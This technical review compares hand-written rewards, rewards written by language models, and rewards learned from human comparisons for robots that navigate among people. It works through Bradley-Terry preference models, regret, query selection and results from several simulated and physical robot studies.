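The researchers trained players with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the players did. Then they changed one training setting, either the discount factor or the learning rate, and ranked them again. The rank correlation between settings was 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Changing the algorithm could matter just as much. In 30 repeated runs, players trained with one reward function went about 28 steps without hunger per game under one algorithm and about 3 under another.

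They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to write a reward for the game. Sixteen (53 per cent) submitted one that encoded the wrong behaviour for at least some positions of the food and water. The usual mistake was to rate each situation on its own and forget that training adds the ratings up. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay by the water and drink for ever.

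Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. This means that a reward they had rejected did clearly better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. The percentage may overstate the problem, because with about four rewards per person and three algorithms, a rejected reward had around nine chances to beat the final choice, and an advantage of four hunger-free steps per game was enough to count. The finding about invalid rewards is more worrying, because writing a reward for a game with four numbers should be far easier than writing one for a hospital corridor.

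Knox and colleagues had earlier found similar problems in published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 and studied ten in detail. All eight groups that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues could compare the score of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. The crash scored higher in seven of the nine.

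The researchers then calculated how often a car could crash under each of the nine rewards before parking scored better. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States and still score at least as well as a parked one. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.

A realistic crash penalty may teach an untrained car never to move, so designers have a reason to set it low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, much as the researchers did with aibo's noise penalty. The low penalties are therefore only weak evidence that a good reward can't be written, though they are good evidence that many published rewards describe a way of driving that nobody wants.

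### A proxemics reward from 2026

The strongest case for written rewards comes from recent ones that are better than those. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, built theirs on Hall's zones. They surround each person with a cost that is highest close to the body and fades over several metres. At each step $t$, software averages this cost over the area around the robot to get a number $C_t$ between 0 and 1. The social term is

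$$r_{\text{prox},t} = -15\,(C_t - C_{t-1}),$$

so the robot loses points as it moves towards people and gains points as it moves away.

They added the social term to two existing navigation methods, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, and tested them among 15 simulated people. Each cell below gives the result without the term, then the result with it.

| Test | Reached the goal | Collided | Closest distance to a person | Time within 0.45 m |
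|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a crowd, AttnGraph | 83% → 87% | 13% → 12% | 0.48 → 0.65 m | 11.1% → 6.6% |
| Crossing a crowd, MultiSoc | 88% → 89% | 11% → 10% | 0.48 → 0.58 m | 12.5% → 9.2% |
| Corridor, AttnGraph | 72% → 74% | 27% → 23% | 0.16 → 0.67 m | 10.9% → 5.5% |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | 60% → 80% | 38% → 20% | 0.19 → 0.71 m | 10.1% → 8.2% |

The robot kept further away and moved more smoothly, while its success rate held steady or rose. Trips took 4 to 17 per cent longer. This is a good result for one readable term, especially as the term helped two different methods. But the two distance columns cover only successful runs, and they measure nearly the same thing as the reward. Nobody asked people what they thought of the robot. A preference study and a trial on a physical robot are still to come.

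Applying the crash test from self-driving cars also reveals a problem here. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, a collision loses 10, and each metre of progress earns 1. On a 10-metre trip, a successful robot gets about 20, one that crashes halfway gets −5, and a parked one gets 0. The order is right, but driving beats parking on average as long as more than one trip in five succeeds, even if all the others end in a crash halfway. A bump from a small robot is much less serious than a car crash, but hardly anybody would accept one on nearly four trips in five.

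It is also unclear why the social term works. Without discounting, the robot would regain whatever reward it lost by approaching somebody once it moved away again, so the term's total would depend only on how crowded the start and end of the trip are. Discounting leaves a small net penalty. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a robot that moves away ten steps later recovers about 90 per cent of what it lost. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the term making good behaviour easier to learn, rather than from penalising bad behaviour much more heavily. If so, the benefit could depend on the learning algorithm.

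Another result fits this explanation. Soualhi and colleagues also tried a cost that depended on which way each person was walking, which seems more realistic. With both methods, the robot then spent more time close to people, and the researchers think the simpler cost gives a steadier signal to learn from. They also found that a larger weight on the social term kept the robot farther from people but made it reach the goal less often.

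### A reward that watches legs

Vaglio and colleagues trained a robot that sees people only as pairs of moving legs, because its lidar is at ankle height. Their comfort term is

$$r_{\text{comfort},t} = -\alpha \sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_{i,t}}{d_{\text{comfort}}}\right)\left(1 + \frac{v_t}{v_{\max}}\right),$$

where $d_{i,t}$ is the distance to the centre of person $i$, $v_t$ is the robot's speed, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $d_{\text{comfort}}$ is 0.5 metres. The paper's equation divides the speed by a quantity called $v_{\text{comfort}}$, but its explanation uses the robot's maximum speed $v_{\max}$, as here. At 0.4 metres from one person, the penalty is 0.03 per step for a stationary robot and 0.06 for one at full speed.

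The formula has two oddities. Because it divides by maximum speed, a robot moving at its limit of 0.2 m/s gets the same penalty as one moving at its limit of 2 m/s. The penalty also starts very late. The robot has a radius of 0.2 metres, so if the distance is measured from its centre, its edge is already within 30 centimetres of the middle of the person's body when the penalty begins. The separate reward for stopping, which starts at 1.5 metres, probably does more to keep people comfortable. Still, anybody can find and fix such oddities in a formula, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

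In simulated layouts not used in training, the robot reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of runs and kept more than half a metre from people 83.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran the policy without further training on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, among five or six people walking indoors. They report that it moved between its waypoints successfully and usually avoided people early, stopping only when someone blocked its way. They don't report how comfortable those people felt.

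The paper also shows how much a reward's effect depends on the training algorithm and the simulation. The researchers trained the same network with the same reward under three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TQC. They also trained a PPO version in which the simulated people were plain discs without legs. "Yielded" is the share of time that the robot stood still when somebody was close in front of it.

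| Training | Reached the goal | Drove into a person or obstacle | Yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.1% | 3.3% | 32.4% |
| SAC | 88.3% | 10.1% | 14.8% |
| TQC | 82.8% | 14.6% | 5.2% |
| PPO, people as discs | 73.1% | 24.5% | 2.9% |

One robot yielded six times as often as another, although both were trained with the same reward for yielding and on the same simulated legs. Vaglio and colleagues chose the reward weights in preliminary training runs. If they used PPO for those runs, overfitting the weights to PPO would produce this difference, though PPO may simply suit the task better.

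A high score for yielding isn't always good, either. A conventional planner scored 64.5 per cent, but it ran out of time in 20.1 per cent of runs, and the researchers suspect that it was sometimes freezing rather than yielding.

### Rewards written by language models

If the main problem is that people are bad at combining variables, software might do it better. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code and asked it to write a reward function as a program. The system generated 16 candidates, trained a policy with each, and measured how well each policy did the task. GPT-4 then revised the best candidate using a summary of the policy's training, and the cycle ran five times.

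The resulting rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. But to choose between candidate rewards, the system needs a score for the finished behaviour. Such a score is easy to define when the task is to turn a cup round, but Kabir and Mysorewala list the lack of standard social metrics among the main setbacks in social navigation.

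Ma and colleagues recognised that a fixed score may not match what people want, so they also tried replacing it with a person's feedback. The person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward accordingly. A large majority of 20 other people preferred the resulting gait, though slightly slower, to the one from the automatic process. The reward was still a readable program, but GPT-4 needed human feedback to write it.

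Newer systems mostly reduce the computation needed for the search or make it more reliable. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) adds automatic tests to check that each candidate program runs and returns output of the right type. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to robots in crowds. Their system first checks whether each candidate ranks recorded runs by success, then progress, then collisions. It then trains small policies, and full ones only at the end.

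They compared the result with a hand-written reward from an earlier system, CrowdNav++, and with two other automatic methods. The last column is labelled ITR, and lower is better. In this line of research, ITR usually stands for intrusion time ratio, the share of time the robot spends intruding on people's paths.

| Source of the reward | Reached the goal | Collided | ITR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2 |
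| *Eureka* | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3 |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2 |
| *EvoNav* | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7 |

*EvoNav* did best on success and collisions, but all three automatic methods did much worse than the hand-written reward on ITR. In a second test, with less random crowds, ITR was 8.9 for *EvoNav* and 3.1 for the hand-written reward. Zhao and colleagues list ITR as a secondary measure, and the first stage of their search doesn't consider it. As long as the search selects mainly for arriving without a crash, it may well sacrifice comfort, even with a stronger language model that would presumably write better programs.

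### Impossible, or fragile and expensive

The evidence is against a general rule that these objectives can't be written by hand. Aibo learned to walk more quietly from a hand-written proxy, and the 2026 rewards produced robots that keep their distance and still reach their destinations. Whether social acceptability can be written by hand is still an open question, because nobody has shown that people approve of those robots, and hand-written distance metrics match human ratings only moderately well.

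The part of the weak claim about poor transfer has better support. In the grid game, changing the training settings almost completely changed how the rewards ranked, and the same navigation reward produced a considerate robot under one algorithm and a pushy one under another. But some of this fragility comes from reinforcement learning in general, so a reward learned from people could be fragile too.

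The claim that writing these rewards by hand takes more work than collecting human feedback is plausible but mostly untested. Designers clearly spend a lot of effort on tuning, but none of these studies compares that effort with the time raters would need to produce an equally good reward for the same robot. Which method takes less work probably depends on the quality being rewarded. For footstep noise, a formula is likely to take less work because one measurable quantity captures most of what matters. For a robot that has to behave well on every errand in a busy hospital, I expect fixing the formula to take more work than collecting ratings.

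## How comparisons between behaviours become a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward at every step, but a rater who compares two trajectories only says which one is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that most later methods use to turn these comparisons into rewards. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games without showing the learner the written reward.

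### The training loop

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs with its current policy, and software records what it does.
2. Software cuts the recordings into clips and shows some of them in pairs to a rater, who picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. A learning algorithm fits a reward model to all the answers so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's output, as it would on a written formula.

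The reward model is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs one number. It can score moments that no rater has seen, so people need to judge only a small share of the learner's behaviour. In Christiano's experiments, they judged less than 1 per cent. Raters compared clips of one or two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to answer, so 700 answers took up to an hour. In the simulated robot tasks, learners trained on 700 answers performed nearly as well as those trained on the written reward.

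The steps have to repeat because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns. Early clips show the robot moving clumsily, so answers about them give little information about how close a competent robot should pass to somebody. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, one system learning to play Pong avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

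*Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) adapts the loop to a robot moving among people. The robot first explores, with a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that raters have varied behaviour to compare. Whenever the reward model changes, the software rescores all stored experience so that the policy doesn't keep learning from outdated scores.

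### From answers to numbers

To fit the reward model, the algorithm needs a rule that predicts answers from rewards. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rewards added up over clips A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

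If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73$. Only the difference matters, so sums of 102 and 101 give the same prediction. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

The algorithm then measures how badly the predictions fit the answers, using the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right].$$

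The sum runs over all the answers. If the rater chooses A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. For a tie, both are one half. In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the rater chooses A and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if the rater chooses B.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. An answer in favour of A increases the difference between the two sums with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model had given to B. An answer in favour of B reduces the difference with a strength of 0.73, so a surprising answer has nearly three times the effect of an expected one. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, these effects balance at a difference of about 1.

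The rater doesn't say which moment of a clip mattered. Suppose someone rejects a clip in which the robot lurches while passing a red door. That answer alone counts equally against the lurch and the door. Separating them requires comparisons of other clips in which the robot lurches elsewhere. With too few answers, the reward model can base its reward on the wrong feature.

Unanimous answers cause a different problem, because the loss keeps falling as the sums move further apart. A single careless click against a difference of 10 would add 10 to the loss and could distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the prediction to $0.9P + 0.05$. The prediction can never exceed 95 per cent, so no single click can add more than about 3 to the loss.

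### What the answers leave open

If the clips in each pair have the same number of steps, comparisons can't reveal a constant added to the reward. With 20-step clips, adding 2 to the reward at every step adds 40 to both sums, and every prediction stays the same.

The best policy, however, can change completely. Suppose the parcel robot gets −1 per step until it reaches the door, so a trip of 50 steps scores −50 and one of 70 steps scores −70. Adding a constant of 2 to the reward for each step changes these scores to +50 and +70, so the robot does best by never arriving. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, report that this problem appeared dramatically in their experiments.

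Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making every run equally long. They also shifted the learned rewards to average zero, which fixes the constant added to the reward, but not necessarily at the right value. In *EnQuery*, the rater compares whole trips of different lengths, so the constant affects the reward model's predictions. But de Heuvel and colleagues then shift the model's output to average zero as well, which discards any information from the comparisons about the constant.

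Comparisons can also fail to show how much better one outcome is than another. In an example adapted from Knox and colleagues, a robot can wait, for a reward of 0, or try to squeeze through a gap. The attempt succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a bump, with a reward of −10. If success is worth 11, the attempt is worth 0.5 on average and the robot should try. If success is worth 9, the attempt is worth −0.5 on average and the robot should wait. Someone who always prefers success to waiting, and waiting to a bump, gives the same answers in both cases. A little inconsistency helps, because how often people choose one outcome over another indicates how large the difference is.

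Motor torque, like stopping distance, cannot be seen in a video. For this reason, the researchers removed the penalties for large torques from the standard rewards for Christiano's simulated robots. An engineer would have to add that penalty back by hand for a physical robot, because high torque wears out the gears.

### Do people add up rewards?

Summing the rewards within a clip assumes that every moment counts equally and that people ignore what is about to happen, and both assumptions are doubtful. People may judge a run mainly by its worst moment, and de Heuvel and colleagues warn that the start and end of a trajectory can have too much influence. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) describes simulated raters with human-like habits, including one that gives each step 10 per cent less weight than the next. A step ten steps before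 the last therefore has about 35 per cent of the last step's weight.

Knox and colleagues object mainly that summing the reward within a clip ignores what happens afterwards. They describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The summed reward is higher for the car that is about to crash, though most people would presumably prefer the one that escaped.

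Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that the robot could still collect from state $s$. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{start}) - \left(R + V^*(s_{end})\right),$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula then uses minus the regret in place of $R$. Suppose the parcel robot is ten seconds from the door, loses 1 point per second, and appears in two clips of two seconds each. In both clips $R$ is −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. If the robot drives towards the door, its regret is $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. If it drives away, its regret is $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$, and the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the clip in which it drives towards the door.

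Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by showing online workers pairs of clips from a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. They first taught the workers what each event in the game was worth in dollars. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss on new answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
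|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss back into a probability. The regret model predicts better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicts individual answers well. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with about 180 or more, both models did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

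This is fairly good evidence that people consider more than what the clip shows, at least when they have a clear goal and know how much each outcome counts. Comfort has no such set values, but fear of an approaching robot is largely about what will happen next, which is a reason to include future outcomes in the model. But a regret-based model assumes that people recognise the best available behaviour, and a bystander doesn't know how well the robot could have braked.

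Regret also takes more computation than summed reward, because $V^*$ changes whenever the reward model does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward is still attractive because it is simpler and more research builds on it. The paper also describes contrastive preference learning, which uses regret but trains the policy directly on the comparisons. This saves computation but leaves no separate learned reward to combine with a written one.

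*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the two models agree when both trajectories start in the same state, run until the task ends, and involve no randomness. In navigation, pairs of complete trips from the same start to the same goal nearly meet these conditions, so showing whole trips avoids most of the disagreement between the models.

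### Choosing which pairs to show

Raters get tired, so it makes sense to show them pairs that will improve the reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the raters' answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed raters the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most.

Another approach is to pick pairs for which the model's prediction is close to 50 per cent, as Wang and colleagues do. The weakness is that a prediction can be close to 50 per cent because the two trajectories really are equally good. Information gain allows for this. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, write it as

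$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward})\right],$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the software knew the person's reward function. Suppose three equally plausible reward models give the following probabilities that a rater will prefer A.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Information gain |
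|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical paths | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| A close pass against a long detour | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 bits |

A rule based only on the average would rate these pairs as equally useful. Information gain and disagreement both favour the pair that compares the close pass with the detour, and that pair is also easier for a person to judge.

Software can also use disagreement between the candidate rewards to decide whether to ask the person a question. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) scores this disagreement from 0, when all the candidates predict the same answer, to 1, when they split evenly, and asks only if the score is above a threshold.

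The benefit of careful selection is less clear. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, by contrast, uses disagreement throughout because it most reliably produced the best policies among the methods compared. Random selection is a reasonable starting point and should at least be the baseline for more complicated methods.

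All of these methods choose from behaviour that the robot has already produced, which may not be varied enough. A deterministic policy takes the same path through a scene every time, so there is nothing to compare. In *EnQuery*, de Heuvel and colleagues solve this by training four policies with an extra term that favours different actions in the same state. The term weakens near the goal, where all four need to converge. The rater sees two routes with the same start, goal and obstacles, so the answer depends only on the route.

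They compared this with showing random four-second clips from different scenes. The rater was a script that always chose the path that stayed further from the person. "Closest distance" is averaged over test trips.

| Training | Closest distance | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 1.2 m | 94.0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| *EnQuery*, 15 answers | 3.2 m | 89.8% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
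| *EnQuery*, 60 answers | 2.1 m | 92.4% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Random clips, 15 answers | 2.5 m | 93.9% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Random clips, 60 answers | 2.7 m | 86.8% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

With 15 answers, *EnQuery* matched the scripted preference clearly better. But from about 18 answers on, the reward model trained on random clips predicted the script's answers more accurately, though each model was tested on its own kind of pair. Oddly, the *EnQuery* robot kept less distance after 60 answers than after 15. This may be because the researchers kept the version of each policy that reached the goal most often, rather than the one that best matched the preference.

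Diverse policies therefore look most useful when each person can answer only about a dozen questions, for example when adapting a robot to a new owner. A script that always chooses the behaviour with more distance is also easy to learn from. A person would probably stop caring about extra distance at some point, and might start to feel that the robot was avoiding them.

### Mixing the learned reward with the task reward

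In navigation, raters usually judge how the robot travels, while a written reward covers arriving and not hitting things. De Heuvel and colleagues combine them with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$r = \lambda \times r_{learned} + (1 - \lambda) \times r_{task}.$$

They used a $\lambda$ of 0.06 in *EnQuery* and 0.2 in their interface study. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of each reward, so even a small value can give the learned reward considerable weight. In the interface study, the learned reward ranges from −1 to +1 at every step, while the task reward ranges from −10 to +20 and reaches those extremes only through one-off events such as arriving. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, arriving is worth 16 points once, while the learned reward can add at most 0.2 points per step, or 10 points over a trip of 50 steps.

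To see what happens when $\lambda$ is too large or too small, suppose the parcel robot has three options. The task reward gives 20 points for arriving and subtracts 0.1 per step, plus another 10 if the robot runs out of time. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores discounting.

| Trajectory | Steps | Task total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past a person | 50 | 15 | −10 |
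| Wide curve | 70 | 13 | 0 |
| Parked in an empty corner | 500 | −60 | 100 |

If $\lambda$ is below 0.17, going straight scores best and the raters' answers have no effect. Between 0.17 and 0.42, the wide curve scores best. Above 0.42, the robot parks, because it can collect 0.2 learned points per step while nobody is near it.

The constant that comparisons can't determine also matters here. Subtracting 0.2 from the learned reward at every step changes the learned totals to −20, −14 and 0. If raters compared clips of equal length, this version fits their answers equally well, but the wide curve now scores highest only when $\lambda$ is between 0.25 and 0.84. With a $\lambda$ of 0.2, which worked before, the robot would now go straight past the person. A value of $\lambda$ from one paper is therefore of little use in another project unless the rewards have the same scale and zero point.

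De Heuvel and colleagues chose 0.2 by trial and error because it kept training stable, and the 0.06 in *EnQuery* came from a search over several values. Neither paper shows how the robot behaved at other settings. Even 0.06 can have a large effect, since in *EnQuery* it more than doubled the robot's distance from the person and made the robot run out of time on some trips.

Some designers set the balance by scaling the rewards. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for care robots, defines comfort terms for force, speed and repeated contact, and scales them so that together they make up 40 to 50 per cent of the highest reward available per step. That share is easier to interpret than $\lambda$, but designers still have to choose it.

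*Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from an existing reward, which may come from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations, and learns a correction to it. If the corrected reward has to predict people's answers, those answers help set the balance. This seems the more promising approach, provided raters see some failures. If the robot reaches the door in every clip they compare, their answers can't show how much arriving matters.

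### Other ways of asking

The table compares pairwise choice with other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the software gets | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | At most 1 bit | Watch two trajectories and pick one |
| Rating | Up to 2.3 bits on a five-point scale | Watch one trajectory and use the scale consistently |
| Demonstration | An action for every moment | Control the robot skilfully |
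| Physical correction | When and in which direction to change | Stand within reach and push the robot |
| Comparative language | Which quality to change, and in which direction | Watch one trajectory and describe an improvement |
| Involuntary signals, such as gaze or facial expression | When somebody reacted, but rarely why | Nothing, apart from accepting a camera |

Ratings contain less extra information than they seem to, because one person's 4 may be another person's 3. Christiano and colleagues report that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both formats with feedback computed from the true reward. Comparisons still worked much better in the simulated robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard for the network to predict. Neither format was consistently better in the Atari games. For judging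 comfort, ratings have the advantage of showing when every option is bad, whereas someone who has to choose between two frightening paths will still choose one.

Demonstrations contain the most detail. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as conveying fine-grained structure, while preferences convey broader judgements of how well a task is going. But some robots have too many joints for a person to steer, so nobody can demonstrate the task on them. Good demonstrations also contain no collisions, so the robot may not learn what to avoid.

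Engineers can combine demonstrations with comparisons. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes methods which assume that a person's demonstration is always better than the robot's own behaviour. Wang and colleagues instead mix the demonstrations with the robot's trajectories and have raters judge them all in the same way. This is safer because people also make mistakes when they steer a robot with a keyboard.

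Physical corrections suit a robot arm on a workbench much better than a delivery robot, which strangers shouldn't have to push. Involuntary signals are an attractive source of feedback from bystanders because they take no effort and come from the people the robot affects. As with skin conductance, though, the cause is hard to identify. Someone who frowns as the robot passes may be reacting to something else, such as an email they are reading.

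Another way to reduce the burden is to let a model that understands images and text do most of the judging. *CLIFT* (2026) has such a model propose several ways of scoring a humanoid's work, then uses a small set of human comparisons to select the best calibrated one. *CoRe* (2026) uses the model's own preferences, with no human involvement. Those preferences may be good enough for judging whether a robot has grasped a cup, but people's own answers are hard to replace when the question is whether a robot frightens them.

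### Telling the robot what to change

Hirota and colleagues tested comparative language on a physical robot arm in a toy kitchen. The arm had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. A person watched one trajectory and typed a suggestion such as "move farther from the stove", instead of choosing between two trajectories.

The software first has to learn what such sentences mean. The researchers collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, and matched pairs of trajectories with sentences describing how the two differed. They then trained one network to turn a trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, and another to turn a sentence into a list $\psi$. Training aligns $\psi$ with the difference between the two trajectories' $\phi$ lists, so $\phi + \psi$ represents an imaginary trajectory that follows the suggestion.

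The software can then treat each suggestion as a Bradley-Terry comparison in which the person prefers $\phi + \psi$ to $\phi$. It also assumes that the person prefers the change they requested to others they could have requested. For example, if somebody mentions the stove, the software assumes that they prefer that change to more speed. One sentence therefore provides many comparisons, though the ones about unmentioned changes are guesses.

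Ten people used both this method and ordinary pairwise choice, giving 20 pieces of feedback with each. Half started with language feedback and the other half with pairwise choice.

| Result | Language | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Called it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Called it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Called it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Language scored 23.9 per cent higher when averaged over all the questions in the final survey. Each response also took 11.3 per cent less time, even though people had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. After every five responses, participants rated the trajectory that the reward model considered best. These ratings were significantly higher with language over the whole session, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth responses.

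In a separate study with ten participants, the researchers compared random trajectories with ones chosen for information gain. Survey scores were 8.31 per cent higher with the chosen trajectories, but the difference in participants' ratings of the robot's best trajectory was not statistically significant. The researchers note that the robot had only 32 trajectories to show, so 20 random ones would overlap heavily with any careful selection.

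The results are encouraging, but the comparison somewhat favours language. The researchers built the training sentences around speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, which were also the main things that could vary in the task. The pairwise condition used random pairs, so some showed nearly identical trajectories, which were slow to judge and gave the software little information. Better pairs might have narrowed the gap.

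Language also works only for qualities that people can name and that the software has learned to recognise. Hirota and colleagues note that their method cannot yet handle a vague request such as "Be careful around that stove". "Slower" and "further away" would cover many complaints about a robot in a corridor. But somebody who finds a robot pushy can still say which of two trips they preferred, even if they don't know whether it turned too late, came too close or never slowed down.

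## What preference learning has achieved on robots

Collecting comparisons is only worthwhile if people prefer the resulting robot to one that an engineer could have built without that data. In a convincing test, researchers would train a policy on people's answers and run it on a physical robot, then have other people meet that robot and a well-tuned alternative without knowing which was which. Few experiments do all of this, and some of the newest have no human raters at all.

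### A hundred answers for a café robot

*Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem to choosing seven numbers. Two are penalties, one for a collision or emergency stop and one for being on course to hit somebody within a set time. The third is that time in seconds. The other four limit speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. In training, each simulated robot received random values for all seven, and the policy took them as input. One policy therefore learned many driving styles, and changing the style later needs no retraining.

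Tuning seven settings takes far fewer answers than learning a reward for every situation. Three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers watched pairs of simulated runs in a café and picked the robot better suited to delivering drinks. After every ten answers, software refitted a Bradley-Terry model and proposed new settings, favouring those whose predicted score was high or very uncertain.

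After 100 answers, the best settings beat random ones in 27 of 30 further comparisons. The researchers then drove a physical robot through a real café with the same layout and showed pairs of videos to the same five people, who preferred the best settings in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Random settings are a weak baseline, though. Nearly a third of them would limit the robot to less than 0.6 m/s, under half of normal walking speed. The participants had also agreed beforehand that the robot should move at about walking pace, keep its distance and not change direction too often. The winning settings match that description, with a top speed of 1.04 m/s, slow turning and penalties close to the strictest allowed. An engineer who had heard the discussion could probably have set most of the seven numbers by hand, but the experiment didn't test a robot tuned this way.

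The participants found it hard to judge speed and distance in the simulated runs, so the researchers displayed numbers beside each run, including the shortest predicted time to a collision and running totals of hand-written scores for progress, stops and distance. Some answers may reflect these scores rather than the motion. The café videos had no such numbers, so the result of 28 out of 30 there is more informative.

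### Walking near the robot

Wang and colleagues came closest to a convincing test of preference learning. Ten students and professionals in robotics compared 1,500 pairs of simulated clips, and the researchers added 500 demonstrations by steering the robot with a keyboard. In a simulated crowd of 15, a robot trained with SARL, an earlier method that uses a hand-written reward, spent 25.1 per cent of its time within 0.3 metres of somebody. The figure was 6.1 per cent for a robot trained on the comparisons alone, and 4.8 per cent for one trained with the demonstrations and an initial stage of exploration as well. Both arrived sooner than the SARL robot.

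The hand-written reward penalised only distances below 0.2 metres, while the test counted all distances below 0.3 metres. Some of the gap may therefore come from a badly chosen threshold, which an engineer could easily change.

The second half of the study is better evidence. The researchers ran the three policies on a physical robot in a 23 by 16 metre open space while ten people walked around it in groups of five. Nobody knew which policy was active. Participants who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot rated the full method clearly higher for comfort and naturalness. One participant liked that the robot "turned left to give me enough space before I got close to it".

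Participants who had stayed further away from the robot gave all three policies middling comfort scores. Wang and colleagues think these participants had too little contact with it to judge. The participants did notice unnatural motion, because the robot's sudden stops were noisy.

Those sudden stops complicate the result. To protect the hardware, the researchers made the robot stop whenever its policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees. The simulator allowed instant changes of direction, so training there did not discourage sharp turns unless the raters disliked them. The stopping rule may have caused most of the discomfort that people felt near SARL. If so, the comparisons served their purpose by correcting a fault that the formula did not cover, but adding a single term for sharp turns might also have corrected it.

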